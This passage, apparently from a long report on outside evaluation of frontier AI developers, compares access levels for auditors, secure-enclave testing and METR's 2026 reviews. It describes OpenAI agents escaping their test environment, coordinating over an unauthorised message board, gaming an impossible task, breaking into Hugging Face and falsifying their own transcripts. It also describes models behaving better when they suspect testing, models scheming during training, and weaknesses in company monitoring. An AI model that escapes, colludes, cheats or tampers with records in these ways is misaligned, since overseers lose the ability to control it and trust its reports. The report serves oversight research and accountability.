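| AL1 | Black-box use of several checkpoints and a helpful-only version; chain of thought; filters on or off; an outline of the training topics; details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | The developer's statements about its own test results | All but fairly obvious weaknesses |
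| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on the reviewer's own data, the probabilities of output words, the filters' responses, and detailed descriptions of the developer's tests | At least 20 business days | That the developer ran its tests as described, and that its outline of the training data is accurate | Abilities or goals that show up only in the model's internal workings |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients and freer fine-tuning; a breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | That the records are complete and honest | Anything that existing white-box methods can't yet detect, and problems outside the model under review |

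Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. AL3 might suit a very large advance in capability, where the decision to release the model depends on the evaluation results.

Even AL1 requires more time than evaluators often get. But Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within companies' reach, because they see little security risk in it and expect existing technical and legal safeguards to handle what remains. Developers have also already provided much of it at various times. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes details of their safeguards. These examples show that the individual pieces are feasible, but not that a company would provide them all together in the weeks before a launch. As for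 AL3, outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model (one whose weights the public can't download) as of January 2026.

More of one kind of access can't fully make up for a lack of another. A backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only in response to a hidden trigger, is very hard to find by black-box testing, even for a reviewer who has the full training data. Extra documents are of little use to a reviewer who has only a week to read them. Still, one kind of access can sometimes partly make up for another. To estimate how often a model gives a dangerous answer, a black-box reviewer has to ask many times and count. A reviewer who can see the probabilities behind each answer needs fewer attempts, which helps in a short evaluation.

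### AVERI's assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues ask how confident an outsider can be about safety and security across a whole company. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor judges the whole from one part. For example, a company might protect its public product well but guard its model weights poorly. Tests of the product wouldn't reveal this weakness, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the product's safeguards.

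Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to rule out more of these errors at each step.

| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Mostly black-box use of several versions; chain of thought; filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
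| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box use of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews across several teams | Months, at least | That the areas they sample are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them | Problems in areas they don't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box use of all models; training data; continuous monitoring; internal safety messages; all relevant staff | Several years | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware |
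| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus logs that reveal tampering, inspections at short notice and several independent audit teams | Continuous | Very little, apart from well-studied cryptography | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

The level determines what an auditor can honestly report. After three weeks at AAL-1, auditors might say they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they could say they had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its rules for releasing the model. At AAL-3, they could say the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. This would require compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power. If its declared projects don't account for all of that power, the company may be training something it hasn't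 mentioned.

This matters for the claim about hacking. A developer under an AAL-1 audit could hand over a weak model and keep a stronger one for its own staff. Auditors at AAL-2 would check that the model they tested matched the deployed one, but they could still miss a model the company had concealed.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Those are small sums for a frontier developer, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

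In January 2026 the AAL designers expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. METR's 11-week investigation of research speed at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length and its use of private data, but it covered only one question. AAL-4 is closer to arms control than to current AI practice, and one of its intended uses was to check whether the United States and China were keeping to a safety agreement.

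AVERI exists to promote audits, and several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that could carry them out, so their support for more auditing is unsurprising. But a sceptic can still use the paper's levels to ask what an auditor didn't check.

### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that outsiders may soon struggle to support any rigorous claim about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. To judge that risk, evaluators need to know how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. This is hard to learn when the model recognizes that it is being tested, and its chain of thought doesn't always reveal this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators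 with only black-box access should assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness affects the results.

Its best evidence comes from an experiment on OpenAI's o3. Apollo measured how often the model took covert actions, then edited its reasoning and measured again. When Apollo removed the passages in which o3 suspected it was being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When Apollo inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Believing it was being tested evidently made o3 behave better. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access couldn't have run this experiment, because it can't edit a model's reasoning.

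Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview suggests that reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either. The model mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, but Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in its activations 6.5% of the time. Using another technique, which turns activations into readable explanations, Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time in a case where the model never mentioned a test.

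I find the o3 experiment more convincing than these percentages.

The experiment changed only the model's reasoning, so the reasoning must have caused the change in behaviour, but the experiment covered just one model. The percentages depend on how well Anthropic's tools read activations, and the double negatives in the sandbagging game showed how easily a probe can give false alarms. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures without similar access, which is a reason to grant it.

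Apollo Research makes three requests:

1. Evaluators should get at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the model's tools and its activations.
2. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do so too.
3. Outsiders should get access equivalent to the internal team's, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

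There is a strong case for the second request. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. An outsider who tests the same model without that option is likely to see less misbehaviour than the company does.

Apollo also wants outsiders to examine how developers train their models. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Apollo argued in July 2026 that a model might begin to scheme, or covertly pursue goals of its own, partway through training and then learn to hide it before the final checkpoint. Apollo proposed three tiers of access, covering intermediate checkpoints, training data, and records of how the developer responded to warning signs. In one scenario from an experiment on o3, an earlier checkpoint sided with its grader over its developer's preferences 40% of the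 time and a late one did so 87% of the time, a change that testing only the final model would not have revealed.

Outside investigators don't usually get this much access. MINT Research notes that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

### What developers could lose

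Developers have good reasons to be cautious. A model's weights are very expensive to produce, and a company can't recall them once someone has copied them. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the case as an example of accidental exposure. The report comes from a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project.

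Someone who learns how a company prepares its data and trains its models may be able to build a similar model without stealing the weights. Researchers have worked out part of a commercial model's structure from the probabilities it gave for its output words, which AL2 would provide. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge between them, and that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Even an evaluator's notes are sensitive, since a list of ways to defeat a model's safeguards would help an attacker.

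Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed two notable security incidents from that year. Attackers stole an API key, a code that gives access to models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident. The stolen key was for public models, which limited the damage, but the theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more serious. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff and confidential material from several developers is an attractive target, and it can't match a large company's spending on security.

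But a developer's secrets can leak even if it keeps evaluators out. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure, and an Anthropic contractor left a folder of training guidance open to anyone. Companies already trust thousands of employees and contractors with sensitive information, so developers should weigh how much risk a few carefully supervised reviewers would add.

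### RUSI's framework for secure access

Hurel and colleagues try to answer that question separately for each kind of access. They held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including people from frontier developers, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists. They then rated how much each kind could contribute to each of several dangers, such as theft, tampering or stolen passwords. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access.

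Every kind of access carried some risk. Even black-box use was rated high-risk for helping people bypass safeguards. Permission to read a model's internals was high-risk for theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change the internals was the riskiest, because an attacker could then remove safeguards or plant a backdoor.

Hurel and colleagues count fine-tuning, the most effective method in the sandbagging game, as a way of changing the internals, but Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2, which they consider unlikely to pose significant security risks. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because tampering is most dangerous when it affects a model that other people will use, and a reviewer needs to change only a temporary copy on the developer's own servers. The reviewer could still train that copy to do something harmful, so the developer would need to log the work and delete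 the copy afterwards.

Most of the framework's other precautions are familiar from ordinary cybersecurity, such as passwords that expire automatically, background checks, records of each session and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. Hurel and colleagues assign every precaution either to the developer alone or to both sides. They acknowledge that their ratings are only indicative, that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples don't necessarily involve evaluators. The framework is a useful checklist, but developers can't use it to estimate how likely an evaluator is to cause a leak.

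### Testing Gemini without seeing each other's secrets

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as the questions in a private test. If a developer sees these questions, they may end up in the training data for its next model, and the test will then overstate that model's ability or safety. But an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's API has to send the developer the questions. The alternative is for the developer to hand over the model's weights, which it will almost never do.

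In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial meant to avoid both risks. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) is the primary technical account. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

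Both tests took place in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose hardware encrypts data in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The enclave produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software it is running, and each side checks that this is the software they agreed on.
2. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both encrypted.
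3. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
4. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the two have chosen.

The third step is awkward because each side may want to hide parts of its own code. The design lets either side black out those parts if the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then approve code it can't fully read, knowing that the code can't leak the questions.

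Anthropic and AISI had tried the method in 2024 without putting real secrets at risk. They used GPT-2 and part of a public dataset, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software. The Gemini trial was the first in which both sides had confidential information at risk.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states flatly that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but in the technical account Trask and colleagues admit to several gaps. Gemini relied on some of Google's proprietary code, which the team could not fully inspect or restrict to the approved list. Outsiders could not independently rebuild part of the operating software to confirm what it was. Google's own services also signed and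 verified the enclave's fingerprint. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the owner of the computers, which here was Google, the company whose model AVERI was testing. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, so it was still trusting Google to some extent.

The public also learned nothing about how safe Gemini is. The technical account contains no scores from either test. According to MINT Research, AVERI graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. For outsiders, the trial therefore only demonstrated a method.

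The demonstration was modest in other ways too. Flash-Lite was a small, cheap model that had been on general release for a year, and it ran on a single chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues name a multi-chip demonstration as the next milestone. *Attestable Audits* (2025) also lists several published kinds of attack on enclaves, including ones that infer secrets from side effects of a computation. Speed is less of a worry, since the protection added less than 5% to the computing work. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort.

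The trial also met none of Apollo's demands, because AVERI saw only Gemini's answers. The same approach could in principle support white-box work. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells protected computing, describes a design by the Brussels group Pour Demain that would let evaluators record and alter a model's activations inside a protected environment, with strict controls on what they take out. Pour Demain has used Tinfoil's product to show that one of AISI's tools for studying models' internals can work in such an environment. Tinfoil has a commercial interest in the idea, and a developer would still have to agree to try it on a leading model.

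Enclaves don't help much with interviews or with records that a company withholds. For sensitive documents, Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, where a small team reads the other side's secrets but takes no part in decisions that could create a conflict of interest. Reviewers could also work at the developer's offices or on devices that it monitors, as some embedded evaluators do under contract. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

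## What have reviewers found inside AI companies?

In 2026 METR published three reviews for which AI developers gave outsiders access to confidential records. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers what AI agents could do inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools to run code or look things up. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how a large group of OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. The third review is the 11-week assessment of how fast AI is improving at Anthropic.

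| Review | Question | Time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Could agents inside four companies start operating without permission? | Assessment window of four weeks | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and private information about how it uses and monitors AI |
| Hugging Face investigation (August) | What did OpenAI's agents do, and why? | Six days on site, over three visits | About 1,300 records of agents' work, more than 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine researchers |
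| Pace of research at Anthropic (November) | How much has progress sped up, and is AI the cause? | About 11 weeks | Scores of unreleased models, research and computing data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews |

### The Frontier Risk Report

Developers let AI agents write code and run experiments on company systems, and these agents often run on models that the public can't yet use. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, a group of agents might take over some of the company's computing power and use it for their own purposes.

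METR assessed the risk of a rogue deployment by asking about means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents can take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment needs all three, so a very capable agent poses little danger of this kind if it never tries to escape control or if the company's monitoring would stop it at once.

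METR gathered six key facts under these headings. It tested internal models shared by the companies, along with some public ones, and combined the results with what the companies told it and with published research. It found that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts, which would presumably make a complicated escape hard to sustain. It also found that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. An agent that will break rules to finish its work could start something unauthorised without having a settled wish for freedom.

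The companies' monitoring matters most for opportunity. In separate reviews in 2026, outsiders tested the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI and found weaknesses. The companies said they had fixed some or all of them, but CNA reported in October that METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to keep them going despite serious security and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months as models improved, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

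Saying that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment does not mean that any of them had done so or probably would. METR kept the word "plausibly" when it described the work in its *Progress Report March* (2026). Robert Wiblin made a stronger claim in a podcast summary, telling his audience that models at all four companies "now have" the means, motive and opportunity.

#### Why METR assessed whole companies

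METR designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals and did not tie it to the release of any model. This suits the risk it was studying, because agents can misbehave before a launch and some internal models are never sold. Two companies running the same model would also face different risks if one gave its agents wider permissions or watched them less closely, and a test of the model wouldn't reveal that difference. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR had already said it was working on ways to measure how well automated systems monitor AI behaviour.

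The weakness of this approach is that reviewers have to get much of their evidence from the company. METR could test a model itself, but it relied on the four developers to tell it how they used and monitored their agents. It acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, since any company could withdraw silently or redact private information. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report doesn't show whose agents could most easily have escaped notice.

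### What OpenAI's agents did in July

Less than four months after METR's assessment window closed, a large group of agents coordinated without OpenAI's knowledge. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with the usual safeguards switched off. Some of the agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI used different outsiders for different parts of the inquiry. OpenAI (2026) said in a statement first published on July 21 that it was working with advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to confirm what the models had done on its own network and to other organisations. It added on July 29 that METR and Redwood would assess the models' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the assessment with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR.

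The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the review. Six covered which models had taken part, what instructions they had been given, the order of events, the models' reasoning, whether they had concealed their actions, and whether they had worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

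The test had contributed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into by the method the task requires. Agents stuck with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have just submitted the answers. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the imagined scorer worked.

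The agents were also surprisingly well organised. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents the reviewers picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to that agent. Some agents ran experiments that might cause them to fail their own task, because the results would help the others. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions and joined it anyway.

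This lends some support to the Frontier Risk Report. For several days, hundreds of agents worked on a joint project that nobody at OpenAI had approved, though it wasn't quite a rogue deployment because the company's staff had launched the agents themselves. The episode also suggests that testing one agent alone can miss behaviour that appears only when many agents can talk to one another.

#### How the reviewers found gaps in their data

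The first visit lasted two days, from July 29 to July 31. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording everything an agent did and its reasoning. The reviewers asked how OpenAI had chosen them, and learned on the second visit, on August 5 and 6, that staff had searched for signs of the intrusion. This method was likely to leave out agents that did other things, such as those that used the message board but took no part in the attack.

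The reviewers described the gaps in their second draft. OpenAI then invited them back on August 15 and 16 and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. Some were already in the first set. The larger collection led the reviewers to revise their report significantly, so their account would have been less accurate if the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned.

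To check how complete the new collection was, the reviewers took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to find where in the transcripts an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The rest was missing mostly because parts of individual transcripts had been lost or cut short. The reviewers believe that a small minority of the agents' communication took place outside the board.

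A harder problem was that some agents had tampered with the evidence, falsifying entries in around 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. Many contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The reviewers therefore gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5% of the agents under investigation. These analysts overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to side with the agents. In one case an agent had plainly acted with malice, but the first analyst did not make this clear. A second analyst then suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the other agents had approved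 the action.

Wijk called the analysis "very credulous" in an interview for the Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, since the reviewers could check them in several ways. The reviewers' descriptions of what the agents were thinking deserve more caution, because they often depended on Sol's summaries.

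#### Two reports on the same day

METR published its 91-page account on August 26, and OpenAI released a 38-page technical report alongside it. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and had no mandate to verify it.

OpenAI set the period for METR's inquiry as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later, while OpenAI's own report began with events in May. METR described the agents' reasoning and quoted it at length, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contained essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models.

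But OpenAI's report revealed more about the company. OpenAI disclosed that an internal team had noticed by May 26 that models were reaching the open internet, and conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. OpenAI blocked that route, but the agents found others. In early July the agents caused an outage, and the people who dealt with it did not know about the improvised message board or understand why it mattered, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*.

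Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR could not investigate how well the company's safeguards worked, how well the company responded, or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers were also not supposed to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. That would have been hard to answer anyway, because OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the main model, and neither the reviewers nor the company's own researchers could question it.

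In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". That is a fair response to its scope, but perhaps not to OpenAI's conduct during it. The company twice gave the reviewers more time and data than it had promised, and METR praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions during a crisis. Even so, the public has only OpenAI's account of how its managers handled the warnings.

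### How fast is AI improving at Anthropic?

METR doubted Anthropic's account of its research speed well before it saw the internal data. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research in its February risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. As in its March review, METR objected to Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey. It also criticised how the questions were asked, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

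Anthropic then let METR carry out its own assessment, which four researchers worked on from mid-August to late October, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, records of how much code staff produced, and internal documents on what AI had contributed to research. The two Anthropic employees who worked with them most closely collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the results. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring the speed of research. Their involvement was a great help, but it also means that employees of the company under review did part of the assessment.

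#### The estimate and the reasons for it

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. According to extracts quoted by thezvi, METR estimated that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

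The unreleased models affected this result because their scores don't fit the explanation that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and the underlying pace had not changed. Anthropic had finished training three of these further models between July and October, and METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that the jump was a one-off.

METR then tried to establish what had caused the acceleration. It was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the explanation, even though models usually improve when a company uses more computing power to train them. It thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had likely played a large part in late 2025.

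METR's estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right in September that AI was not causing a sustained doubling, because "most" of the increase could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was and AI accounts for just over half of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.5 times the old rate. If AI accounts for nearly all of the increase, the figure is close to 2.

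Employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express reported that those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures came from interviews and informal polls on Slack. They are hard to reconcile with the company progressing only twice as fast, unless employees overestimate the benefit or the extra work does little to improve the models. Both are probably true to some extent. METR found the self-reports difficult to interpret.

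METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It saw no evidence of significant ones, but it was not confident in this finding because its view had changed several times as it received more information. Staff said AI was still mainly helping human researchers and not yet making the most important contributions by itself, though METR saw signs that this could come soon.

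#### Disagreements and doubts

Scripps News reported uncertainty and disagreement within METR's team about what the data showed. Most, but not all, of the staff on the project had come to think that the pace had about doubled. METR had not expected a substantial acceleration when it began, which makes it a little less likely that its expectations biased the finding.

The index may also exaggerate the change because it measures well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and progress may be slower on the messier work that makes up much of research. The comparison would also be misleading if Anthropic's earlier progress had been unusually slow. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, so an average over the whole year could understate the latest pace.

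METR could not check everything. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant data. The public can see far less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. An unnamed sceptic quoted by Mother Jones said the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who takes the risk very seriously, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

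Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on the day of publication. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. The second reason is serious, but it would justify withholding almost any evidence on this subject, and outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic applied it too broadly.

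### What had the companies not already published?

The companies had already published more than one might expect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each of the company's engineers was producing eight times as many lines of code per day, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. According to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and a system card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was therefore not much higher than the published estimates.

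METR's more important addition was its finding that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News. METR compared the public and private versions with other internal data. Nobody outside the company could have established this from published documents. METR also supplied the finding about computing power, which rules out the most ordinary explanation for the speedup.

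The Frontier Risk Report drew on system cards, which had already described individual models breaking rules, and added a new comparison of four competing companies. METR tested each company's most capable internal models in the same period and considered the results alongside private information about how the company monitored its agents. None of the four could have produced this comparison alone, although METR chose not to publish the parts that would have ranked them.

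At OpenAI, outside reviewers revealed more about the models than about the company. OpenAI had disclosed the attack in July, and it told a security conference in early August that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. METR added a detailed account, much of it in the agents' own words, of how hundreds of agents organised themselves, recruited one another and tried to falsify their records. OpenAI itself disclosed that its staff had seen warning signs seven weeks before the attack.

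## Who pays reviewers and controls what they publish?

METR could examine OpenAI and Anthropic only because both companies invited it. A developer picks its own reviewers, decides what they may see and for how long, and doesn't have to invite them back. The law requires a large public company that parts ways with its financial auditor to hire another, but an AI developer can usually go without an outside reviewer.

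This can affect evaluators' work even if nobody makes a threat. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

METR has been unusually open about the pressure. In a footnote to its Hugging Face report, it wrote that it depends on good working relationships with companies and was aware that it might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. These concerns influenced how it drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR made similar admissions about the Frontier Risk Report, saying that it set a fairly high bar for challenging a company's redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. METR stands by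 the conclusions of both reports. The omissions may have been harmless, since a careful reviewer would drop an indefensible claim anyway, but readers can't tell how many there were.

Evaluators gained some bargaining power in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let them work inside the companies and other large developers backed outside review in the White House accord. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says evaluators had occupied a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry two months earlier. The companies now needed credible reviewers and had few to choose from. But nobody had settled who would fund the reviewers, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

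### What reviewers agreed to in 2026

The terms varied a good deal during the year, even between reviews by the same evaluator. The table's details come from METR's two reports, CNA for the OpenAI pilot, and Anthropic's statements to the press and on its website.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Access | What the company can redact or block | What the reviewer can say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
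| Frontier Risk Report: METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (from February) | METR's donors; the companies give free use of their models | Most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought; private information about how each company uses and monitors AI | Any of its own non-public information. It could also leave the project silently, but had no right to approve the public report | METR could note redactions, but did so only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |
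| Pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring: METR and Redwood Research (July 21 to August 11) | METR takes no payment from AI companies | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort and on OpenAI's devices | Sensitive information; the two sides also agreed to publish only a broad summary | Could not independently disclose them |
| Hugging Face investigation: METR and Redwood Research (July 29 to August 16) | METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free API credits | Six days on site, more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, and talks with staff | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Could describe them in words agreed with OpenAI, and state whether any important ones remained undescribed |
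| Accenture at Anthropic (announced September) | Anthropic | Employee-like access planned; more limited at first | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators new to it | Not settled when the partnership began |
| METR's six staff at Anthropic (announced October) | METR | Office, company hardware and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Narrow categories of information; no veto over findings | Can challenge them publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed |

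A company taking part in the Frontier Risk Report could leave silently at any point until it approved the release of its own information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left. A company that disliked its results would have had more reason to leave than one that was happy with them, so an exercise on these terms could make the industry look safer than it is.

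METR offered the option to get companies to take part, and in return it could publish without their approval, which some of its earlier agreements had required. It sent the four companies a courtesy draft a week before publication and made only minor changes in response, to correct errors or add information. But it also removed some interesting supporting details at the companies' request, without marking the gaps, because it didn't think those details changed its conclusions.

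OpenAI's redactions to the Hugging Face report show how a company can remove some of the evidence for a conclusion without changing the conclusion. METR's private report to OpenAI included more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name. Separately, METR revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. Paraphrasing was a sensible compromise, but readers have to trust that METR's wording reflects what the agents wrote.

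OpenAI imposed stricter terms on the monitoring review, although the two projects overlapped by two weeks. The public got only a summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. Withholding much of a report like this is reasonable because it describes ways for an agent to escape monitoring. It is harder to see why the reviewers couldn't disclose that OpenAI had removed something, since saying only that wouldn't help an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

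### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators in a September 12 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Embedded evaluators are outside reviewers who work inside a developer with almost as much access as an employee. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would also expand outside evaluators' access, and a few days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them.

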